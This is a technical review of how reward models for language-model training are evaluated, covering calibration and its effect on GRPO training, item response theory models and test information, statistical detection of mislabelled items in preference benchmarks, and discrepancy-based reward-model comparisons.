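| Decision model | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Next-word judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Known answers | – | – | 76.9% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |

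The decision model had about half the calibration error of the next-word judge, but the policy trained with the decision model scored only 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the judge. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, and each reward had only one training run. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed by one point.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the small difference to how GRPO compares responses in groups of eight. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so there was no difference in correctness for either reward to detect. The better reward could help only in the remaining groups. When just one of the eight answers was correct, the decision model scored it highest 59% of the time, and the next-word judge did so 52% of the time.

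This explanation concerns ranking, and the decision model was better at both ranking and calibration, so the experiment can't show that calibration produced even the 1.3 points. Some of the calibration error may also have been harmless. The next-word judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy, and GRPO removes any part of such an error that is the same for all responses in a group.

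The result is therefore compatible with the near-zero correlations in the flipped-label experiment. One study measured agreement with a gold model on fixed pairs, and the other measured the correctness of single answers during training. Neither found that a reward with lower ECE produced a clearly better policy, and neither varied calibration while holding the ranking fixed.

Calibration can change with the prompts. In a further run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The decision model had been slightly underconfident on the full set of problems, but on these its average probability was 0.28 and only 17% of the answers were correct. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the known answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the lower score to the overconfidence,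 but the decision model also separated right from wrong answers less well on these problems, and the reward in this run included partial credit for sound early steps.

Other subjects showed a similar pattern on fixed responses. With the Platt scaling fitted on mathematics, the ECE was 0.074 on general-knowledge questions and 0.142 on code. Refitting with 100 labelled code answers reduced the ECE on code to 0.090.

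## Item response theory: difficulty, discrimination and test information

A reward model's accuracy depends on the test pairs as well as the model itself. In the noise model above, the same reward model is less accurate on responses from a single policy than on a benchmark with varied responses. Similarly, a score of 80% shows less knowledge on an easy exam than on a hard one. Item response theory handles this by giving separate numbers to the test-taker and to each question. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) traces the theory to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley and credits Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service with most of its later development.

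The test-takers in item response theory can also be algorithms, as in *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021), or language models, as in Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* (2025). The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

### Ability and difficulty

Each test-taker has an ability θ that is not directly observable. For each item, P(θ) is the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers correctly. The graph of P(θ) is called the item characteristic curve and is usually S-shaped, low for weak test-takers and approaching 1 for strong ones.

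The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

$$P(\theta) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

An item's difficulty b is the ability θ at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For an item with b = 1, the probability of a right answer is 12% at θ = −1, 27% at θ = 0, 50% at θ = 1 and 88% at θ = 3. A harder item has the same curve, shifted to the right.

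In the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information about a test-taker's ability. Two reward models that each get 80 of the same 100 items right have the same estimated ability, even if they fail on different items. As Truong and Koyejo point out, this justifies ranking reward models by plain accuracy only if the Rasch model fits the data.

### Discrimination, guessing and ceilings

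Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) therefore adds an item discrimination a:

$$P(\theta) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

The curve's slope at θ = b is a/4, so a larger a makes it steeper. Take two items with b = 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. A test-taker with θ = −2 has a 2% chance on the first and a 27% chance on the second. At θ = 2 the chances are 98% and 73%. The first item is therefore harder than the second for weak test-takers and easier for strong ones. The ability estimate now also depends on which items a test-taker gets right, because it weights each right answer by the item's a. Plain accuracy weights every item equally and loses some of this information.

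Test-takers can also choose the right option by luck. The three-parameter model (3PL) raises the bottom of the curve to a floor c:

$$P(\theta) = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

Random choice gives c = 0.5 for a pair and c = 0.25 for a set of four responses. At θ = b, the probability of a correct choice is halfway between c and 1, which is 75% for a pair, and the slope there falls to a(1 − c)/4. Baker writes that testers don't consider values of c above 0.35 acceptable in practice, and the value for a preference pair is well above that limit.

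The four-parameter model (4PL) also lowers the top of the curve, from 1 to a ceiling d:

$$P(\theta) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

*Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) explains that, in education, a ceiling below 1 allows for lapses of attention by able students. In a benchmark, it can also indicate a wrong label, because even the best models then fail to match the recorded answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses this idea to look for labelling errors in preference benchmarks.

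Each model includes the simpler ones as special cases. Setting d = 1 turns the 4PL into the 3PL, and also setting c = 0 gives the 2PL. If every item then has the same a, the result is the Rasch model.

### The Rasch model and Bradley-Terry

The Rasch formula σ(θ − b) has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). Bradley-Terry compares two responses, using data on which one people chose, while the Rasch model compares a test-taker's ability θ with an item's difficulty b, using data on right and wrong answers.

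The Bradley-Terry and Rasch models can both apply to the same preference pair. Bradley-Terry gives the probability that people prefer the first response, based on the qualities q of the two responses. The Rasch model gives the probability that a reward model identifies the labelled winner, based on the reward model's ability θ and the pair's difficulty b. A small gap in quality usually makes a pair difficult, but a pair with a large gap can also be difficult if the worse response is long or confident and many reward models favour such responses.

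### Three assumptions

First, the models above assume that a single ability explains performance on every item. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that this assumption generally holds for language-model benchmarks. Truong and Koyejo are more doubtful, because benchmarks often combine several capabilities and two models with the same average score can be good at different ones. If one reward model is better at safety and another at mathematics, their order on a single θ scale depends partly on the benchmark's mix of safety and mathematics items. Researchers can fit several abilities instead, but this requires more data and no longer gives a single ranking.

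The second assumption is local independence. Among test-takers of equal ability, a right answer to one item must not make a right answer to another more likely. Ten pairs built around the same programming bug would probably violate this, because a reward model that misses the bug once is likely to miss it every time. The ability estimate would then look more precise than it is, because the theory treats the pairs as ten separate pieces of evidence.

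The third is monotonicity, meaning the chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises. A reversed label breaks this because stronger reward models choose the response labeled wrong more often. In the 2PL, such an item has a negative discrimination parameter *a*. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, calls this case pathological and says no one would use such an item in a test.

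Most reward models always give the same response the same score, so running a benchmark again gives the same result on every item. A 70% probability of getting an item right can therefore describe the share of equally able reward models that get it right, or the share of right answers one reward model gives over many items with the same parameters, but not repeated attempts by one model at one item. The standard error discussed below describes how much an ability estimate would change with a different set of similar items.

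### Why the scale is a convention

The answers don't determine where zero lies on the ability scale or how large one unit is. In the 2PL, one can replace θ by Aθ + B, b by Ab + B and a by a/A for any positive A, and every probability stays the same because

$$\frac{a}{A}\big((A\theta + B) - (Ab + B)\big) = a(\theta - b).$$

Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. They resolve it by convention, usually by setting the mean of the abilities in the sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Land and Bikel add a penalty to the fit that pulls the abilities towards this mean and standard deviation. In the Rasch model, fixing a at 1 already sets the unit, so only the zero point has to be chosen.

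With this convention, θ = 2 means two standard deviations above the average of the models in that sample. If researchers add twenty weak models and fit again, a reward model's θ changes even though the model is the same. Abilities from two separate fits can't be compared directly, even if both have a mean of 0. To be comparable, the fits need some items or test-takers in common, or samples similar enough to treat as equivalent.

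### Item information and the standard error

An item helps to measure ability only if test-takers of different ability have different chances of answering it correctly. To turn this into a formula, let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is

$$\ell(\theta) = u \log P(\theta) + (1 - u)\log\big(1 - P(\theta)\big),$$

and its derivative with respect to θ is

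$$\ell'(\theta) = \frac{P'(\theta)\,\big(u - P(\theta)\big)}{P(\theta)\big(1 - P(\theta)\big)}.$$

At the true ability this derivative averages 0. The variance of u is P(1 − P), so the variance of the derivative is

$$I(\theta) = \frac{P'(\theta)^2}{P(\theta)\big(1 - P(\theta)\big)}.$$

This is the Fisher information of the item. The numerator is large if the chance of a right answer changes quickly with ability, and the denominator is the random variation in the answer. For the 2PL, P′ = aP(1 − P), which gives

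$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(\theta)\big(1 - P(\theta)\big).$$

The maximum is a²/4, at θ = b. Under local independence the log-likelihoods of the separate answers add up, and so does their information. The test information and the standard error of the ability estimate are therefore

$$I_{\text{test}}(\theta) = \sum_i I_i(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I_{\text{test}}(\theta)}}.$$

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all with a = 1.5 and b = −1, and no guessing.

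| Ability θ | Expected accuracy | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 50.0% | 56 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 81.8% | 33.6 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.6 | 1.34 |

At θ = −1, the benchmark's standard error for ability is about an eighth of the sample's standard deviation. At θ = 2, where accuracy is about 99%, it is almost five times as large. Two models with abilities of −1.5 and −0.5 would differ by about 36 right answers, while two with abilities of 1.5 and 2.5 would differ by fewer than 2. Reaching a standard error of 0.13 at θ = 2 would take about 2,300 of these items, or 100 items with difficulty b = 2.

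The standard error is an approximation that works poorly at extreme values of θ. A model with θ = 2 has a one-in-three chance of getting all 100 items right. If it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more probable.

An item with high discrimination a concentrates its information near its difficulty b, so it is less informative about models whose ability θ is far from b. With b = −1, an item with a = 3 has an information of 2.25 at θ = −1, compared with 0.56 for a = 1.5 and 0.06 for a = 0.5. At θ = 2 the order is reversed, with 0.001 for a = 3, 0.024 for a = 1.5 and 0.037 for a = 0.5. To measure reward models across a wide range of ability, a benchmark needs items across a wide range of difficulty. Alternatively, an adaptive test estimates θ after each answer and then picks the item with the most information at that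 estimate.

Zhou and colleagues found a mismatch like the one in the table's lower rows when they fitted a 4PL model to 11 general benchmarks with 41,871 items. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest language models had abilities well above 3. The estimates for single items are unreliable because they used results from only 12 language models, and twelve right-or-wrong answers are too few to estimate an item's four parameters. The overall gap is still plausible, since the strong models answered most items correctly on many of the benchmarks.

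### What a guessing floor costs

The example above assumes that the weakest test-takers get almost everything wrong, which isn't true of a test where they can guess. Putting the 3PL curve into the general information formula gives

$$I(\theta) = a^2 L(1 - L)\left(1 - \frac{c}{P}\right), \qquad L = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \quad P = c + (1 - c)L.$$

The first part is the information without guessing, and the factor 1 − c/P is the share that remains with guessing. At θ = b, where P = (1 + c)/2, this share is (1 − c)/(1 + c), which is one third for a pair (c = 1/2) and 60% for a four-way item (c = 1/4). The table shows the standard errors for the same 100 items at each value of c.

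| Ability θ | No floor | Floor of 0.25 | Floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 1.47 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Guessing reduces the information an item provides, especially about weak reward models, because most of their right answers are lucky. It also moves the point of greatest information above the item's difficulty, b. A pair is most informative for a reward model with an 81% chance of getting it right, and a four-way item for one with a 68% chance.

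By this calculation, a four-way item from RewardBench 2 gives more information than a pair from the original RewardBench. At θ = b, 100 four-way items give as much information as 180 pairs. They need fewer prompts but slightly more responses to score, 400 instead of 360. The comparison holds a and b fixed, but in practice adding two more wrong responses to a pair makes it harder, which helps to measure strong reward models but may not help with weak ones.

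### When the floor is below chance

A weak reward model scores each response rather than guessing at random, so a systematic bias in its scores can make it choose wrong answers more often than chance would. The length-based baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, for example, did worse than guessing on checked answers. A model that always prefers the longer response fails on every pair whose wrong response is longer.

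Human tests show the same effect. In *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), a study of a multiple-choice physics test, one item had an estimated floor of 0. The suggested reason is that one wrong option strongly attracts students who don't understand the physics. Land and Bikel likewise note that the floor, c, can fall below the chance rate when a wrong answer systematically attracts models.

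Fixing c at 0.5 for every pair can therefore give misleading results. If the true floor is 0.2, the pair keeps 67% of its information at θ = b, twice as much as the fixed floor implies. The fitted curve also can't fall below 50%, so it treats consistent failures by weak reward models as bad luck. Estimating c separately for each item avoids both problems but requires enough weak reward models. Partchev warns that if an item is so easy that hardly anyone needs to guess, the software usually just returns its default value for c, the chance rate.

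For given values of a and b, an item is most informative when c = 0. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) points out that an adaptive test with no restriction on c would use only items with no guessing. By this standard, pairs with a tempting wrong response are especially useful. But if the wrong response is always tempting because of its length, the test mainly measures resistance to length bias, which may not be the ability a developer wants to measure.

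### Answers with more than two grades

Many judgements have several ordered levels, such as a rating from 1 to 4. The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, gives an item one discrimination and a separate threshold b_k for reaching each level above the lowest:

$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_k)\big), \qquad b_2 < b_3 < b_4.$$

The probability of each level is the difference between two neighbouring curves. With a = 1.5 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5, a test-taker with θ = 0.5 reaches at least level 2 with probability 90%, at least level 3 with 68% and level 4 with 18%. The probabilities of levels 1 to 4 are therefore 10%, 23%, 50% and 18% (the rounded figures add up to 101%). Because the thresholds lie at different points on the scale, one graded item can provide information over a wider range of ability than a right-or-wrong item with the same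 a. The same model can describe a judge that rates responses, with the responses in place of test-takers and their quality q in place of ability.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the approach to continuous scores. It assumes that a score is normally distributed with mean μ = σ(θ − b) and variance kμ(1 − μ), where k sets the amount of noise. The information in the mean is the squared slope divided by the variance:

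$$\frac{[\mu(1-\mu)]^2}{k\,\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}.$$

This is the 2PL formula with a² = 1/k, so items with less noisy scores have higher discrimination. The exact formula has another term, because the variance also changes with ability. Including that term in the ability updates shifted the estimates by a median of at most 0.004.

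## Reward models as test-takers: what a preference benchmark can measure

Item response theory treats the reward models in a preference benchmark as test-takers and the labelled pairs as items. Each reward model has an ability θ, and each pair has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. Accuracy counts every pair equally, including pairs that all reward models get right and pairs whose label is wrong.

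Land and Bikel fitted a model of this kind to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items. Some of the items came from four preference benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, in which a judge has to pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult question. The rest were factual multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K.

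Only six of the 114 models are dedicated reward models, which score each response separately. The other 108 are general language models, which read the candidate responses side by side and pick the better one. The fitted difficulties and discriminations therefore mostly describe how language models judge. They apply to reward models only to the extent that the same pairs are difficult for both kinds of model.

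### Pairs that every model answers alike

A pair helps to compare models only if some of them get it right and others get it wrong. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items (8%) because all the general language models gave the same answer, usually the correct one. Many of these were clear-cut safety cases. The general language models all gave the same answer on about a fifth of the 2,652 RewardBench items in the study, compared with fewer than 1% of the 1,385 items from RewardBench 2.

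An item that every model gets right adds one correct answer to each model's total, so it doesn't change the ranking but does shrink the gaps in accuracy. If a fifth of a benchmark's items are like this, two models that differ by 5 points on the remaining items differ by only 4 points overall.

Constant items, on which 108 language models agree, can still reveal errors in a model outside the panel. The filter did not use the answers of the six reward models, so some of the removed items may separate reward models from one another. A developer would want to know if a reward model fails an item that the language models agree on.

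On 27 of the removed items, every general language model disagreed with the benchmark's label. Land and Bikel read these items and concluded that 22 had the wrong label and 5 had no clear winner.

### A statistical test for wrong labels

Better judges should agree more often with correct labels and less often with wrong ones. Land and Bikel looked for labels that better judges match less often, using the four-parameter model, in which d is the chance that an extremely able model matches the label.

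They fitted it in two stages. In the first, they kept the 16,300 items on which stronger models generally did better, gave all items in a subset the same discrimination, and fixed the floor at the chance rate and the ceiling at 1. This gave an ability estimate for each of the 114 models. In the second stage, they held the abilities fixed and fitted a, b, c and d separately for each of 19,164 items. Fitting everything together would have meant estimating about 80,000 parameters, with a high risk of settling on a poor solution.

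The fitted ceiling turned out to be a crude signal. It was above 0.999 for 12,357 items, so it couldn't rank them, and one item with a wrong label had a ceiling of 0.73 because the fit had settled on a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 0 and once with it forced to 1, and compared the results:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1),$$

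where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model. With a ceiling of 1, the curve can only rise with ability. With a ceiling of 0, it can only fall. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better, which suggests a wrong label.

Suppose five weak models and five strong ones judge a pair, and four of the weak models but only one of the strong ones agree with the label. The best-fitting curve that doesn't fall as models get stronger is a flat line at 50%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.69. A falling curve can give the weak models a probability of 80% and the strong ones 20%, which raises the average to −0.50, so Δℓ is 0.19. If the weak and strong models swapped answers, Δℓ would be −0.19.

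Δℓ was positive for 874 items, or 5% of those fitted. To check this, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read arguments for both sides from strong models and decide whether each label was correct, wrong or a matter of taste. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

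This success comes mostly from strong models' answers differing from wrong labels. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the label gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. The forced-ceiling test adds a few points and avoids an arbitrary choice of how many top models to count.

The check isn't fully independent, because GPT-5.4 is a strong model and belongs to the panel. Removing it from the panel left the ranking of items almost unchanged. But if strong models share a bias, such as one toward long, well-formatted answers, both the panel and GPT-5.4 could reject a correct label. Land and Bikel also read the items with Δℓ above 0.05 themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many failures accurately but sometimes judged a label correct when they considered the choice a matter of taste.

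The test can flag correct labels. In GPQA, it flagged 6 of 165, though Land and Bikel treated all of them as correct because experts had written and checked the questions. On the flagged questions, weak models seem to guess while stronger ones converge on a tempting wrong answer, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong label. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the test to choose items for human review, not to change labels automatically.

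### Where wrong labels come from

The most common source of faulty labels is a mechanical rule for choosing the winner. RM-Bench, for instance, tests whether judges prefer style over substance by pairing a short correct answer with a long answer that contains a planted error. Some of the short answers no longer do what the user asked. In one programming item, the "correct" response restates the task in a sentence and includes no code, while the "wrong" one contains a working program. The test flagged 32% of the benchmark's hard chat items. In RewardBench, some labels come from scores that GPT-4 assigned. One of these labels marks a longer answer on Japanese business etiquette as better, though it tells the reader that women are expected to lead meetings.

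Benchmarks also contain errors from older datasets. One JudgeBench problem is to find how far a hawk's dropped prey travels. The original textbook answer is 209.1 metres, but it was recorded as 198.7 when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro, and the error carried over to JudgeBench. Both JudgeBench responses are therefore incorrect, the one labelled correct (198.7) and the one labelled wrong (202.7).

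Other items have no single best answer. Some multiple-choice questions list the same answer twice in different notation, and one RewardBench pair consists of two reasonable slogans for an environmental charity. Such items may be acceptable as training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but on a benchmark any disagreement with the label counts as an error.

RM-Bench accounts for 596 of the 874 flagged items, partly because it makes up to nine items from a single original pair by varying the style of both responses. An error in the original pair can therefore appear up to nine times. Items made from the same pair also violate local independence.

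The test flagged 10% of the fitted items in RewardBench 2 and 4% of those in RewardBench. RewardBench 2 has far fewer constant items, but more of its variation may come from bad labels. An item that strong models fail looks difficult whether the problem lies in the question or in the label.

### How wrong labels can reward the worse model

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. Reward model A ranks 90% of pairs correctly, whether or not their labels are correct, so it matches 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86.0%. Reward model B matches 88% of the correct labels and 78% of the wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is 87.5%, so the benchmark ranks B above A even though B is the worse model.

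The 78% figure comes from Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It agreed with 78% of the labels that the test flagged on preference benchmarks, compared with an average of 38% for its peers. If 5% of labels are wrong, a 40-point difference in agreement with them changes accuracy by 2 points, and if 10% are wrong, by 4 points. That could easily change the order of models near the top of a leaderboard.

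Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The first is accidental contamination. Skywork trained the model on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which overlap with the benchmarks' sources, so the model may have learned some of the wrong labels directly. The second is overoptimisation for the benchmarks, which can happen if developers use published benchmarks to guide synthetic training data or to choose between versions of a model. Skywork hasn't released V2's training data, and the model's answers alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Land and Bikel also note that a model may share a benchmark's labelling rule for some other reason.

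The other reward models showed no general tendency to agree with wrong labels, but a panel of six is too small to show how rare this tendency is.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

A pair on which two reward models agree can't show which model is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore looked for the pairs on which the models disagree most. Their method needs labels only after it has found those pairs, and it doesn't require fitting item parameters.

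They took 1,000 prompts from six existing benchmarks, rewrote them into more complex versions and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored all the responses, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, they picked the ten pairs of responses with the largest values of

$$\big|\,[\tilde r_A(y_1) - \tilde r_A(y_2)] - [\tilde r_B(y_1) - \tilde r_B(y_2)]\,\big|,$$

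where r̃ is the rescaled score. Ten reward models form 45 combinations, which gave 450 pairs to judge instead of the 10,000 possible ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each pair, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned the results into a ranking.

The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, apparently the model that Land and Bikel singled out, came last with 24.9%. The order was stable over five runs with different prompts and responses. The choice of judge also mattered little, since Claude matched the majority vote of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 sampled pairs.

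The agreement rates measure how often each reward model matches the judge on the most extreme disagreements between models. When two models order a pair in opposite ways, exactly one of them matches the judge, so the average rate has to be close to 50% (the ten rates average 49.9%). A rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the reward model is worse than guessing in general, and two models that agree on almost every pair could still have very different rates.

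The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If a reward model gives one response an extremely low score, rescaling squeezes its other scores together. The method then mostly selects pairs on which the opposing model's scores differ widely, and a model is more likely to be right when its scores differ widely.

A bias towards short answers could explain both of the results for Skywork's V2 model. In one example from Luo and colleagues, a Skywork model scored the shorter of two answers about lemmings higher, while the judge chose the longer one. Many of the wrong labels in RM-Bench also favour a very short answer. A reward model strongly biased towards short answers would agree with those labels and lose to a judge that favours fuller answers, even if the benchmark was not in its training data. Measuring the V2 model's agreement separately on wrong labels that favour the longer answer would help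 to test this.

### How many test-takers a fit needs

The data can be thin, as on the *JudgeBench* page from AIMS Lab, a research group at Stanford University. The lab took 2,897 responses from 19 judges on 350 items, fitted a Rasch model to 80% of them and tested its predictions on the rest. The AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.858 on the fitted responses and 0.747 on the held-out ones. Guessing would give 0.5.

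So a single ability per judge and a difficulty per item do predict new answers, but the drop suggests that the model also fitted a lot of noise. Each item has about eight responses on average. By the information formula, the standard error of a difficulty estimated from eight responses is at least 0.7. An error of 0.7 can turn a 50% chance of a right answer into 67%. One of the 19 judges got the same result on every item, so its ability has no finite estimate.

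Estimating discrimination is harder still. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted item response models to 25 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and medicine, mostly with a panel of 12 language models. On 21 of the 25, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters preferred equal discrimination for all items. On the other four it preferred separate discriminations, but the fitting procedure had trouble producing reliable estimates of them. Difficulty estimates were much more stable. After the researchers removed any one of the 12 models, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the old ones. Twelve models therefore seem to be enough to order items by difficulty, but not to find out which items discriminate best. (None of these were preference benchmarks, and removing one model at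 a time doesn't show what would happen with an entirely different panel.)

Larger panels give different results. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 192 language models and rejected equal discrimination on all eight safety benchmarks they studied. Discrimination estimates varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

But even this panel didn't identify the best items reliably. The researchers split the models into random halves, fitted each half separately and took the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select items whose discrimination was overestimated, just as best-of-N tends to select responses whose scores are too high. Pulling extreme estimates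 towards typical values raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

Land and Bikel's test needs less precision because it depends only on whether a curve rises or falls. When they cut the panel from 114 models to 57, the share of wrong labels among the top 100 items dropped only from 98% to 97%. It was 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. They left out near-duplicates, meaning models whose answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's. Related models still make related mistakes, so the panel provides fewer than 114 independent sets of answers.

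The six dedicated reward models alone could not support such an analysis, because six right-or-wrong answers can form only 64 patterns, too few to estimate an item's difficulty and discrimination precisely. AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* has item-level results for 270 benchmarks, including results from 188 test-takers on 1,824 items of RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues. That should be enough to cautiously estimate discriminations. Other preference sets in the collection have far smaller panels, with 32 judges in AIMS Lab's *Preference Dissection* and seven in its *JudgeTuning LMSys human agreement*.

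### One ability or several

A single θ can also be the wrong summary of a model's ability, however large the panel. In Land and Bikel's data, the six reward models did better on preference benchmarks than their overall ability implied, and worse on factual multiple-choice questions. The deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability. A developer who used the overall θ to choose a reward model would therefore underrate all six as judges of preference.

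Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found larger departures from a single factor. One factor explained 47% of the variation in their models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three explained 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. Preference benchmarks often combine these two skills in one safety section, so a reward model's score on that section depends on the proportion of each kind of item.

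Even a large set of items can hide such differences. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 reasoning questions. Their model, the latent space item response model, places test-takers and items on a map and subtracts the distance between them from the Rasch formula:

$$P = \sigma\big(\theta_m - b_i - \|z_m - w_i\|\big),$$

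where z_m is the position of model m and w_i that of item i. Two models with the same θ can then succeed on different items.

Items on the map often grouped by correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". In a task about detecting lies, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. The researchers therefore added a term for each model's tendency to do well on items with a particular correct answer. Two models' total scores differed by only 14 correct answers, although exactly one of them was right on 2,158 questions. They ranked 396 and 344 when the score included the term, and 814 and 97 when it did not.

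These were reasoning questions with no preference data, but preference benchmarks have similar patterns. A generative judge may favour the response shown first. A dedicated reward model can't have that bias, but it can gain accuracy by favouring longer responses, as NaiveVerbosityModel did on human votes.

Choosing between accuracy and θ also means deciding what to measure. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. With θ, the item response model defines what counts as ability, and the developer has to decide whether that definition fits the purpose.

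### Precision and predictive validity

A benchmark with high test information can rank reward models precisely on whatever its items have in common, but a developer wants to know which reward model will train the best policy. AIMS Lab's *Validity* makes the general point that people read a benchmark score as a claim about something beyond its items. Checking that claim takes evidence from outside the benchmark, such as results from policy training, which neither Land and Bikel's work nor the discrepancy competition included.

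Choosing items for their information could even make a benchmark worse at predicting policy quality. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs test whether a reward model resists long answers, with a = 3, and 70 test factual accuracy, with a = 1. The length pairs determine 30% of plain accuracy. The ability estimate weights each right answer by a, so the length pairs' share of it rises to 90 of 160, or 56%. If all the items have a difficulty near the reward model's ability, the length pairs supply 79% of the information. This extra weight would help only if resistance to length mattered most for the policy.

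Results from RewardBench 2 suggest that this concern is real. The benchmark's factuality section had the lowest discrimination of all 32 subsets, at 3.6, in the first stage of Land and Bikel's fit. Yet the same section was the best single predictor of the results in Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 experiment. The comparison is rough, because the discrimination estimates come mainly from general language models and the predictions from 113 reward models, but it shows that a section with low discrimination can still have high predictive validity.

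The discrepancy competition has a similar problem. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B clearly won it, but in the Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, the policy trained with that reward model did slightly worse than the model it started from.

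## Discrimination across the policy's responses: the reward model as a measuring instrument

A preference benchmark measures a reward model's ability θ, but during policy training the reward model is itself the measuring instrument. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, each with some quality q, and the reward model's scores have to separate the better responses from the worse ones. Item response theory also applies here, with the responses as test-takers and the reward model as the test.

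### Slope, noise and the spread of quality

The simplest model of this measurement makes the score a straight-line function of quality plus an error:

$$r = m + s\,q + e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2).$$

The constant m is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. The slope s is the average rise in score per unit of quality, and τ is the standard deviation of the error. With s = 1 and m = 0, this is the random-error model from the section on accuracy.

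Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a score r is −(r − m − sq)²/(2τ²). Its derivative with respect to q is s(r − m − sq)/τ², and the variance of that derivative is the Fisher information about quality:

$$I(q) = \frac{s^2}{\tau^2}.$$

A quality estimate based on one score has a standard error of τ/s. With s = 1 and τ = 0.5, the information is 4 and the standard error is 0.5. This reward model orders two responses correctly 92% of the time if their qualities differ by 1, 76% of the time if they differ by 0.5, and 56% of the time if they differ by 0.1. The plot of these percentages against the quality gap is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve of a test item, and a higher s/τ makes it steeper.

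Information describes the reward model alone. How well its scores separate the responses of a particular policy also depends on how much those responses differ. If quality has variance σ_q² across the policy's responses to a prompt, the reward variance is s²σ_q² + τ². The share of it that comes from quality is the reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{s^2\sigma_q^2}{s^2\sigma_q^2 + \tau^2}.$$

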